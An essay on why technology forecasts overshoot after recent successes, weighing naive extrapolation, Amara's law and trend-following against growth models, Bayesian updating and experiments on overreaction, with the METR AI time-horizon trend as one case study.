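# Overexpectation in technology forecasting: predictions that project recent success forward, "only more so"

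## What the pattern is and what would count as evidence for it

Technology forecasting is the attempt to estimate which technologies will arrive, when, and what they will change. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, date the serious study of the future to the years after the Second World War. RAND, a think tank that the US Air Force created, developed methods such as scenarios (plausible stories that expose planners' assumptions) and the Delphi technique, which pools the judgments of a panel of experts. The record since then is mixed, and critics repeatedly complain that after a striking success or a shock, forecasters predict a future that looks like the recent event, only bigger.

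After astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, forecasters expected space to become a major industry within a few decades. During the Internet boom of the late 1990s, commentators announced a "new economy" that had escaped the old limits on growth. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many security experts expected terrorism on that scale, or worse, to become a regular part of life.

Each case begins with a recent surprise. Forecasters then predict further events in the same field and the same direction, but on a larger scale. In *The scam of those who see the future in today*, a newspaper column from January 2006, the British economist John Kay called this habit "naive extrapolation", in which people seize on a current trend and project it "to exaggerated extent and with exaggerated pace". He wrote in a later column that extrapolation assumes "the future will be like the past, only more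 so".

Some forecasts fit the pattern only partly. *Revisiting Space*, in The Space Review, reports that in 2001 the American television presenter Lou Dobbs described the success of Internet companies and then predicted that within ten years space commerce would compete with the Internet for business people's attention and money. His forecast doesn't meet the "same field" condition because it projected success in one field onto another.

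A forecast can fit the definition and still be sound. Sometimes a surprise is the start of something larger, and a forecaster who then expects more of it is reading the evidence well. The error is overreaction, which means changing a forecast more than new information warrants. Underreaction means changing it too little.

### Four ways for a forecast to be wrong

A technology forecast can contain four claims: that the technology is possible, that it will arrive by some date, that a certain number of people will use it, and that its use will change society. The Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, shows that some of these claims can be right while others are wrong. AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, exhibited it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. Forecasters expected 100,000 sets in use by 1975. In 1969 the Institute for the Future, a think tank founded by former RAND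 staff, told AT&T to expect 3 million in the United States by 1985, with revenues of $5 billion. Some enthusiasts thought electronic meetings would eventually make meeting in person obsolete.

The story comes from Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes* (1989), a critique of failed forecasts. Vipul Naik reproduced long passages of the book in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*. The forecasters were right that the Picturephone was possible but badly wrong about its use, because customers would not pay a much higher price for something Schnaars called "awesome and amusing but essentially unwanted". They were also wrong about its effect on society, since business travel carried on. Whether they were wrong about the basic idea depends on when one asks. Schnaars classed the Picturephone as a failure. In 2014, Naik's *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* counted it as an error of timing, because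 smartphones and webcams had by then made video calls ordinary.

An early forecast for the fax machine is a purer case of bad timing. In 1968, when businesses used only about 4,000 of the machines for correspondence, one executive expected sales to climb to 500,000 within a few years. Sales did take off, reaching nearly 300,000 in 1987. Naik points out that how much such a mistake matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. An error of two decades is ruinous for a company deciding whether to spend a few million dollars on development, but may hardly matter to somebody sketching the long-term future.

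A forecast can be wrong about society even when the technology arrives and spreads. Rejeski and Olson mention the "leisure society" that the sociologist Daniel Bell and others expected from industrial automation, which did not follow even though factories automated.

### Three rival views

On the first view, forecasters generally overreact to recent events. Kay attributes this to the visible proof that recent events provide, as when an audience hears about the Internet's potential and sees a fast connection on every desk. Incentives also encourage overreaction. Richard Clarke, a White House terrorism adviser, spent years warning about al-Qaeda. By Kay's account, his colleagues disparaged him both before and after the attacks, while people who had ignored the threat and later exaggerated it kept their jobs. A reviewer for the National Space Society found the same habit in space futurists,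 who extrapolate from a programme as large as Apollo and assume that budgets will keep rising.

If this view is right, expert agreement offers little protection against overexpectation, because the opinions of experts who are all looking at the same recent success are not independent. Woudhuysen, in *Back to the future again*, a review of *Megamistakes*, praised Schnaars's chapter on the mood of the 1960s, when experts were almost unanimous and could hardly break free of their times.

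Amara's law is a rival account, in which people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was an American futurist and president of the Institute for the Future, the same think tank that had forecast 3 million picturephones. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his remark to 1978. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, places it in the 1960s but says nobody is sure who said it first. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider included a version in his 1965 book *Libraries of the Future*, where he already called it "a modern maxim".

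The versions of Amara's law use different time spans. Licklider contrasted one year with five or ten. Bill Gates, in a 1996 version recorded by the quotation site WIST (2023), contrasted two years with ten. Amara gave no numbers, which makes his version nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a disappointing technology is still in its short run.

The economist Shane Greenstein makes a decent economic argument for Amara's law in his Digitopoly column *Amara's Law* (2026). In the short run, he argues, engineers underestimate friction from procurement rules, training, compatibility and users' settled routines. In the long run, they underestimate how much changes once thousands of firms have worked through those frictions and built on each other's results. One of his examples is digital music. MP3 compression worked, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that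 people wanted it, but nobody had the licences or payment systems to run a lawful business. An observer of the lawsuits and falling revenues could reasonably have concluded that the technology's importance was exaggerated, but streaming reorganised the industry over the next two decades. Greenstein attributes both errors to forecasters looking at the technology and neglecting the economy it enters.

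One set of forecasts fits poorly with the law's claim about the long run. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) revisits a 1967 list of innovations that the Hudson Institute, another think tank, considered almost certain before 2000. The list did well on electronics, with fax machines, real-time banking and perhaps even pocket phones, although it missed the personal computer. In other fields it was far too bold, predicting personal flying platforms, human hibernation and programmed dreams. Even over a period as long as 33 years, the forecasters overestimated progress in most fields and underestimated it in one, though this is a single list.

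On the third view, recent trends are the best guide and doubters err more often than enthusiasts. Matt Ridley stated this view in the title of his column *The track record of forecasters, except through extrapolation, is poor*, written after pollsters had wrongly called the 2016 Brexit referendum. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, applies the same reasoning to space. It argues that people who bought Internet shares in 1999 often lost fortunes, but people who dismissed the Internet as a fad made the bigger mistake, and that doubters of commercial space are now repeating it. The piece supports this with railways and container shipping, where steep falls in transport costs transformed economies. But people remember those cases because they succeeded, and judging what a steep fall in cost usually leads to would also require the cases where little happened.

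Computing gives the trend view much better support. Schnaars thought most forecasts of growth markets "grossly optimistic", but he made an exception for computers, where even boastful predictions had come true. His explanation was that computing changed steadily in one direction, while other industries changed erratically. Naik adds that many kinds of firm stood to gain from better computers, so progress did not depend on whether consumers wanted any one product. He also argues that if one trend keeps growing exponentially while the others stall, it eventually outweighs them all, so a sceptical rule that holds everywhere except in computing may miss most of what matters. Kay made the doubter's mistake in the same 1998 essay, when he compared the Internet with the car, the aeroplane and electric power, and judged online shopping "a rather minor novelty".

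A good enough record of forecasts and outcomes could distinguish the three views. If forecasters generally overreact, then forecasts made just after a success should be too high however far ahead they look, and the people who raised their forecasts most should have the largest errors. Under Amara's law, the same forecasts should be too high for the near term and too low for the long term. If the trend view is right, extending the recent trend should be more accurate than cautious experts, whose forecasts should mostly be too low. Which view is right may well differ between computing and transport.

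### Why famous failures prove little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser noted that most arguments on the subject rest on anecdotes. Believers in long-range forecasting list a few forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics list a few that failed badly. Examples of both are easy to find. For the Chicago exposition of 1893, prominent Americans foresaw home telephones and air travel. In 1900 an American engineer predicted that the letters C, X and Q would be obsolete by 2000.

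The engineer's forecast appears in *What we got wrong*, a review by the EU Institute for Security Studies, a foreign-policy think tank. The review sorts failed forecasts under six causes: staying too close to the present, extending a trend without asking what might change it, assuming that the new must replace the old, fear or hope, missing knowledge, and policy changes that prevented the predicted outcome. It also concludes that people's response to a technology is harder to foresee than the technology itself. Concorde, for example, flew well but lost money, while text messaging, a sideline for its developers, was an instant success.

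These are sensible observations, but the review covers only expectations that were not met. Even if most failed forecasts extended a recent trend, most successful ones may have done so too, and a collection of failures cannot show the difference. Some of the verdicts have also aged badly. The author held that translation "will always require input from a human translator" and, before Covid-19, used swine flu to show that people assume the worst about pandemics. The author also counted a prediction that an AI would win a Nobel Prize in the 2020s as wishful thinking before that decade had begun.

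Famous forecasts can also be misquoted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser (2016) traced the dispute and found clear errors elsewhere in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is one of the most repeated but among the least reliable, although Muehlhauser documents very optimistic forecasts that Minsky and others did make in those years.

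Hindsight also makes outcomes seem to have been obvious all along, so whoever expected something else looks foolish. But a forecaster can be wrong without having reasoned badly. In 1937 experts thought the world's oil would last another 15 years. They were working from the known fields, and nobody could have counted the fields not yet discovered.

Warnings raise a separate difficulty. A warning can prevent the thing it describes, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning was justified. Many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, when two-digit dates rolled over, but very little went wrong. Kay called the alarm one of the most successful scams of modern times, while the EUISS author counted it as a successful warning because technicians had fixed the problem in time.

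### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with forecasts that somebody wrote down in advance, in words that others can check. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which is easy to check, with a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which is hard to check because "wide" could mean thousands of users or billions.

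The forecasters should also have stated how confident they were, so that their calibration can be checked. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone is weak evidence of skill, since anyone can achieve it by giving heads a 50% chance on each of a long series of coin tosses.

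Next, whoever runs the test must choose the forecasts without regard to how they turned out, which is hard to do. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them by his own preferences, and found poor records throughout. He then added several successful forecasters from memory for comparison, and warned that this introduced bias.

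Finally, the test needs a simple benchmark, because a forecast is only impressive if it beats one. The simplest is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the latest value will stay the same. For the fax machine, it would have been more accurate than the 1968 executive's forecast for years, but much less accurate by 1987. Another benchmark, trend extrapolation, assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. A 1983 article applied it to married American women aged 25 to 44 and found that their rate of participation in paid work would reach that of married men, 97.1%, in only fifteen years. According to the EUISS review, the share of married women in work levelled off at about 60% in the early 1990s.

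Another benchmark is the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Somebody judging the Picturephone in 1969 could have asked what share of new household devices had found a mass market within fifteen years. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends this "outside view" over a scenario built from the special features of the case. The weakness is the choice of class, since household devices and telephone services might have quite different base rates. Base rates are also of little use for events without precedent.

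The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from tournaments, in which organisers score many people's answers to the same questions. People with top records in these tournaments are called superforecasters. But most questions in the best-known series, the Good Judgment Project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran for one to six months, and skill at that range may not carry over to forecasts twenty years ahead. Muehlhauser looked for a study that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts of ten years or more and avoided the faults above, but by 2019 he had not found one.

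## Theory: how far a recent surprise should move a forecast

Identifying overreaction requires some idea of how far the forecast should have moved, which depends on the process behind the surprise. A jump in sales could be temporary, the early part of a climb that will soon level off, or one more step in a climb that will continue much further. Forecasters often can't tell which from the jump alone.

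### A quantity that returns to its average

Some quantities fluctuate around a stable average, as the growth of a company's profits often does. The number that matters for these is persistence, the share of a departure from the average that survives into the next period. Call it p. If the quantity stands x above its average today, the best forecast for h periods from now is a departure of

p^h × x

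With a persistence of 0.5, a departure of 10 should shrink to 5 after one period, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three. A forecaster who sees the same data but believes the persistence is 0.9 expects 7.3 after three periods, nearly six times the correct figure. This forecaster rightly expects a decline but underestimates its speed. After ten periods the departure should be about 0.01, but the mistaken forecast is still 3.5.

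Forecasters can just as easily underreact, for example by assuming a persistence of 0.5 when it is really 0.9. Forecasting no change means assuming a persistence of exactly 1. A forecaster who expects the recent past "only more so" expects the departure from the average to grow. That would require a persistence above 1, which is impossible for a quantity with a stable average.

Estimating persistence requires a record of past departures and how quickly they faded. Such a record exists for profits but not for public enthusiasm about a new technology, so a forecaster has to borrow the estimate from a reference class, which is hard to choose. People do seem to have some sense of persistence. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) reports that professional forecasters revise their forecasts more for series that are more persistent.

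### Growth with a ceiling

Many technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then level off as they run out of new users. The result is an S-curve, which looks exponential early and flattens at a ceiling. In the commonest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

k × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the quantity grows exponentially. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

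Suppose something stands at 1% of its ceiling and is doubling every year.

| Years from now | Exponential forecast (% of ceiling) | S-curve (% of ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |

For three years the two columns differ by at most half a percentage point, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By the seventh year the exponential forecast is impossible and more than twice the true figure.

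The error depends on how close the forecast comes to the ceiling. On a logistic curve, a forecast equal to 8% of the ceiling is about 7% too high, while a forecast equal to 64% is about 63% too high. Extrapolation is therefore harmless as long as the ceiling is remote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that in models of runaway growth in AI, a curve that fits only for a short time may still fit over a very large range of capabilities if the plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point. If the ceiling in the example were a million times the present level, a forecast of yearly doubling would stay less than 10% too high for sixteen years.

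So the forecaster needs to know where the ceiling is, and early data are almost useless for finding it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, prove this for a family of curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Two such curves with ceilings of one million and one hundred million users can be identical until the smaller one reaches half a million, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before then could not distinguish them. Three perfect measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster already knows the curve is logistic, and real measurements contain noise.

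New products are likely to be especially hard to forecast because their first buyers are enthusiasts. If enthusiasts differ from other people, their behaviour is no evidence of when the majority will buy or how many will. A survey of the executives who bought the first fax machines couldn't have determined the size of the market in 1987.

Fitting an S-curve as a precaution tends to produce the opposite error, a forecast that is too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves to the case numbers as they came in. Until the real turning point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the day the forecast was made. Early estimates of the ceiling likewise drift towards about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, warns of the same bias and adds that noisier data make it worse.

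Real forecasts have failed in this way. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to US census figures from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could never exceed 197 million. It was about 331 million in 2020. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and for decades afterwards others kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose. A July 2020 paper forecast 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but within fourteen months there had been at least ten times that many.

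A recent case comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. In 2025 it reported that their time horizon at a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a given success rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the results for 15 leading models and put its turning point at 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in raw task length, so a few recent models almost entirely determine the result, whereas METR fitted its line to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits weren't directly comparable, and said they aimed to show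 how fragile the exponential forecast was.

Later models exceeded the S-curve that Ge and colleagues had fitted. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can at most double after that. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used METR's trend to forecast that the horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours within two months, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving rapidly and were getting harder to measure. Ge and colleagues were right that the early data couldn't exclude a plateau, but the data couldn't locate one either, and their fit put it in the wrong place.

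Knowledge from outside the series helps in estimating a curve's ceiling. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and a household appliance can't sell to many more households than exist. Even partial knowledge is useful. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from before the turning point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated the exercise 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. They advise treating a fitted ceiling as a lower bound when no such knowledge is available, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly.

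### A rare event

Trends are no help with events that have happened once or never. A standard model for these is the Poisson process, in which events occur at random and independently of each other at a constant average rate. The forecaster doesn't know the rate, so the calculation starts from a prior, a spread of possible rates weighted by how plausible each one seems. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior because its two parameters have a simple interpretation. With shape a and rate b, the forecaster reasons roughly as if b years of observation had already produced a events. The expected frequency is a/b per year, and the chance of at least one event in the next T years is

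1 − (b / (b + T))^a

For terrorist attacks of some very large size, with a = 1 and b = 50 years, the chance of one within ten years is 1 − 50/60, or 17%. If an attack happens in the following year, the forecaster adds one event and one year, so that a = 2 and b = 51, and the chance of another within the next ten years rises to 1 − (51/61)², or 30%.

This revision nearly doubles the expected frequency, from one attack in 50 years to one in about 25. But a decade without another attack is still more than twice as likely as a decade with one. Someone who looked only at the latest year and expected one attack a year would put the chance of another attack within a decade above 99.99%.

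The size of the revision depends heavily on the prior, so a critic who accuses others of overreacting has to defend a particular one. If the expected frequency stays at one attack in 50 years but the forecaster's prior knowledge is equivalent to having observed ten attacks in 500 years, the same attack raises the ten-year chance only from 18% to about 20%. If the forecaster knows almost nothing, with a = 0.1 and b = 5, it raises the chance from 10% to 66%. A sharp reaction to one event can therefore be reasonable for someone who had little relevant experience before it.

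The model also assumes that attacks are independent. If an attack reveals an organisation that can repeat it, or inspires imitators, the chance of another should rise by more than the model implies. If it prompts governments to close the gap that the attackers used, the chance should rise by less, and might fall. The model covers only how often attacks happen, so expecting the next one to be bigger requires a separate argument.

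### When extrapolation is right

Critics of futurism often treat extrapolation as a mistake in itself, but for some processes it is the best forecast available. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied a simple one, a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady average amount, μ, plus random noise:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + noise

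The best forecast for h years ahead starts from the latest value and adds h times the estimated μ. Surprises in this process don't fade. If the cost of solar panels falls more than expected this year, the old trend continues from the new, lower level.

A surprise also affects the estimate of the trend itself, and this is where forecasters can go badly wrong. If the forecaster averages the yearly changes over the last m years, a surprise of size x in the latest year moves the forecast for h years ahead by

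x × (1 + h/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead, averaging over 16 years multiplies the surprise by about 1.6, averaging over five years triples it, and taking the latest year alone as the trend multiplies it by eleven. In this setting, the "only more so" forecast comes from averaging over too few years.

To test the method, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, as of various past dates, using only the data available at each date. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Forecasts based on more years of data had smaller errors, and the longest window they tested in detail, 16 years, did best. Errors grew with how far ahead they forecast, at about the rate the theory predicts. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no detectable bias, but beyond that progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. On this evidence,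 a simple trend line slightly overestimates long-run progress, whereas Amara's law says people underestimate it.

They also found that a surprise in one year tends to be followed by a smaller one in the same direction the next. Their estimates of the share that carries over ranged from a quarter to nearly two thirds, so a forecaster who shifts a forecast by only the size of the surprise is probably moving it a bit too little.

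Farmer and Lafond's results look better than a real forecaster could expect because, of their original 66 technologies, they dropped the 13 whose costs showed no significant decline over the whole record. These included nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Nobody at the start of those records could have known which technologies to drop. The test supports extrapolation for technologies with an established record of improvement, but is much weaker evidence about new ones.

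Even with a good trend, a forecast should be a range. The price of solar modules had been falling by about 10% a year, and Farmer and Lafond expected this to continue. They still gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

### A formula for overshooting

The cases above concern how forecasts should move. For how they do move, the leading formula is diagnostic expectations, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, used to explain booms and busts in lending. In it, people start from the forecast that the evidence warrants and then overshoot in proportion to the latest revision:

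forecast = warranted forecast now + θ × (warranted forecast now − warranted forecast before the news)

If θ is zero, the forecast moves as much as the evidence warrants. In surveys of professional forecasters, the estimated reaction to news is about twice the warranted size, which means a θ of about 1.

If the quantity with a persistence of 0.5 was at its average last period and has just jumped to 10, the warranted forecast for the next period is 5. Before the jump, the forecast was 0, so with θ = 1 people expect 5 + (5 − 0) = 10. The quantity then falls to 5, which disappoints everybody. Because the fall matched the warranted forecast, it contained no news, so the correction term is zero and people now correctly expect 2.5. Their excess optimism has disappeared without any bad news, whereas a forecaster who simply overrates persistence would stay too optimistic for many periods.

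Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news, while the average of their forecasts underreacts. This happens because each forecaster has only part of the news, exaggerates that part, and ignores what the others know. The average doesn't always underreact, though, and stock analysts' consensus forecasts of the long-term earnings of large American companies overreact.

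### Availability and representativeness

Two habits of mind described by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman are the usual suggested causes of overexpectation. The first, availability, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky's review *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) gives the standard example, in which most people wrongly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. News coverage can also distort people's estimates. In one study, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely tracked which deaths newspapers reported.

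Availability explains why people give a recent, vivid event so much weight, but it explains less well why they would expect something bigger. Yudkowsky describes research on people who live on flood plains, who treated the worst flood in their recent experience as the upper limit on what could happen and so prepared too little. If people generally reasoned this way, forecasters after Apollo should have expected more Moon landings and nothing more ambitious.

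Representativeness, the habit of judging an outcome's probability by how typical it seems of the thing in question, is a better explanation. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment at a congress of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities because the invasion made the story more convincing, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone.

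Diagnostic expectations express this habit as a formula. It multiplies each outcome's true probability given the news by how much more likely the news has made that outcome, raised to the power θ, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a striking technical success leads to a major new industry 10% of the time, and an ordinary advance does so 1% of the time. The success makes a new industry ten times as likely, so with θ = 1, a forecaster who has just seen one would put the chance of a new industry at 55%. The true chance is still only 10%, but a new industry comes to mind first because people associate it with striking successes.

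Frydman and Frydman object that Kahneman and Tversky explained their results with assumptions specific to each experiment, and that those results don't justify one rule under which people overreact in every setting. I think this objection is especially strong for technology, because the estimates of θ come from forecasts of things like interest rates and earnings a few months or years ahead, and nobody has shown that the same value applies to a twenty-year forecast of space travel.

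### Expectations that attract money

Technology forecasts often affect what they predict, which the analysis so far has ignored. People who expect an industry to grow invest in it, and the investment pays for factories and research that make it grow. Under Wright's law, which forecasts costs about as well as time trends do, costs tend to fall as cumulative production rises. An exaggerated forecast that attracts enough money can therefore bring about some of the progress it predicted.

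Bordalo and colleagues give evidence that optimism increases investment. In a survey of chief financial officers at large American companies, firms planned more investment when the officers expected higher earnings, and those expectations were systematically too high after profitable years. The survey alone can't show that optimism caused the investment plans, because good prospects might raise both. An experiment is more persuasive. Researchers gave randomly chosen people different information about house prices, and the resulting changes in expectations affected how much they intended to invest in housing. However, the experiment covered only intended investment, and in housing rather than new technology.

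Self-fulfilling forecasts usually come only partly true. Suppose the warranted forecast for an industry's sales is 50, the popular forecast is 100, and the money the popular forecast attracts closes 30% of the gap. Sales reach 65. The popular forecast is wrong by 35, but it would have been wrong by 50 if nobody had acted on it. Comparing it with actual sales therefore underestimates how far it overshot the evidence.

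Overexpectation can also reduce later investment. *Real Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) adds a degree of overreaction, estimated from company earnings forecasts, to a standard model of the economy. In the model, good times predict later disappointment and falling investment. An industry that grew partly on inflated expectations then loses some of its funding when those expectations fall, and it may grow less than the technology could have supported.

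## Experiments: how people react to new information

Experimenters generate the data themselves, so they know the correct forecast and can measure how far people depart from it. With Apollo, nobody knows the process that produced the outcome, so nobody knows exactly how much forecasters should have changed their predictions afterward.

### Forecasting a random series

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) asked people to forecast numbers that a computer generated by a simple random process. For the main experiment, described in their 2021 draft, they recruited 207 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant saw a graph of 40 past values, then spent 40 rounds forecasting the next two values and seeing the first of them. Accurate forecasts earned more money, and the average bonus was $3.34.

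The researchers randomly assigned each person a series with a long-run average of zero and a persistence between 0 and 1. When persistence is 0, the best forecast is always the average, and when persistence is 1, it is the latest value.

Afrouzi and colleagues then calculated how much people's forecasts rose for each extra point in the latest value. People forecast as if the series had that much persistence. The table shows what this means for someone who has just seen a value of 40, twice the typical size of the random shocks.

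| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Correct next forecast after a 40 | Participants' next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 8 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 32 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 40 | 40 |

People adjusted their forecasts to how persistent each series was, but not enough. The error was largest when the latest value was least useful for predicting later ones, and it disappeared when the latest value was the best predictor. Participants' not knowing the true persistence doesn't explain the error, because a standard statistical procedure that uses only the values they saw comes very close to the correct forecasts.

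The last row leaves out a small error of another kind. Estimates in the *Internet Appendix* by Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues imply that, when persistence was 1, people who had just seen a jump of 10 expected a further rise of about 1.6. This is the closest the experiment comes to "only more so". When persistence was 0.6 or less, people expected a jump to shrink, but not by enough.

Training in the subject made little difference. Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the task with 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science, and told 110 of them what type of process they were forecasting and that it was fixed. When the true persistence was 0.2, the informed students' forecasts implied a persistence of 0.65 and the other students' forecasts implied 0.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paying people more for accuracy neither reduced their overreaction nor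 raised their scores.

Other participants made forecasts for one period ahead and for five or ten periods ahead. They overreacted more at the longer horizons, which matters most for technology forecasting.

### Why the latest value counts too much

Afrouzi and colleagues explain these results by the effort that using old data takes. To forecast a fluctuating series, a person needs an idea of its long-run average. The latest value is already "on top of the mind", while going back over the earlier ones takes work. So people start from the latest value and correct it only partly with older data. If the latest value is x and has a weight of w in a person's estimate of the average, the forecast for h periods ahead is

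p^h × x + (1 − p^h) × w × x

where p is the true persistence. The first term is the correct forecast and the second is the error. The figures in the table imply a w of roughly a half.

The error grows with the horizon because a distant forecast depends almost entirely on the estimated average. Suppose the persistence is 0.6 and the latest value is 40. The correct forecast for ten periods ahead is about 0.2, but a person with a w of 0.5 expects about 20. Someone who knew the average but thought the persistence was 0.85 would expect about 8. Afrouzi and colleagues found that no single mistaken value for the persistence could fit both people's short and long forecasts.

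They also tested the mechanism directly. In one version of the task, they drew a red line on the graph at zero, the true average. In another, people had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Either change removed at least three fifths of the overreaction in forecasts of the next value. Telling people that the long-run average was zero removed only a fifth to a third, and the statistical evidence for even that is weak.

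Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo reach a different diagnosis in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (2025, revised July 2026). They compared three explanations for overreaction. People may overestimate the persistence of the series, be overconfident in private information, or follow diagnostic expectations, in which forecasts overshoot in proportion to the latest justified revision.

Participants forecast a series for 40 periods. The researchers told them its exact formula, including the persistence, which was either 0 or 0.6. In half of the treatments, each person also received a private, noisy hint about the current value before forecasting it. The noise was as large as the random shocks in the series, so the correct response was to move halfway towards the hint. If the formula gave 10 and the hint was 16, the best estimate was 13.

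The experiment makes it possible to distinguish the explanations because they imply different behavior. Overconfidence in a hint can't cause overreaction when there is no hint. Diagnostic expectations shouldn't cause it when persistence is 0, because the latest value then justifies no revision for people to exaggerate. But people overreacted at a persistence of 0, with and without hints. Duffy and colleagues estimated that overestimating persistence, alone or combined with overconfidence, explained 80% of overreaction cases, and overconfidence alone explained 13%.

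The two teams disagree about what people get wrong. Most of Duffy's participants overestimated the persistence, but they also misjudged another part of the formula, which left their implied long-run average about right. If technology forecasters make the same errors, their excess optimism should fade at long horizons, whereas it should remain if they are like Afrouzi's participants. Duffy and colleagues asked for forecasts only one period ahead, so their results can't resolve the disagreement. Afrouzi's set-up is probably closer to technology forecasting, because nobody tells a forecaster the formula behind an industry's growth.

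Both teams' results count against diagnostic expectations as a complete account, although the formula may still describe part of the error. They also limit how far one can generalise from the laboratory. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) found no underreaction in the experiments reported in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, whereas stock analysts' forecasts of next quarter's sales underreact for most companies. As in the laboratory, though, the reaction depends on persistence, and analysts underreact less, or overreact more, when a company's sales growth is less persistent.

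### Weak and strong evidence

Much older experiments seemed to show the opposite error. Participants learn that a bag or deck has one of two known compositions, see a draw from it, and estimate how likely each composition is. They usually adjust their estimates too little.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) argues that earlier experiments found underreaction because they used only strong evidence. In those with a single draw, the favoured colour or suit had always made up at least 60% of the bag or deck. The 2024 study included decks much closer to an even split. Its 500 participants saw one card from either a green deck, with more spades than diamonds, or a purple deck, with more diamonds than spades. The researchers had picked the deck at random, and participants estimated the chance that it was the green one.

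People showed the usual underreaction when the evidence was more than 60% accurate. Below 60%, they overreacted, and they treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong. If 52% of the green deck were spades and 52% of the purple deck were diamonds, drawing a spade should raise the probability that the deck is green from 50% to 52%. Someone who doubled the strength of that evidence would say 54%.

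People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence because they usually know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they respond moderately to both. In support of this explanation, Augenblick and colleagues found that the pattern was stronger in people who were less sure of their answers and in people with less experience of the task. A second experiment varied the starting odds and gave the same result.

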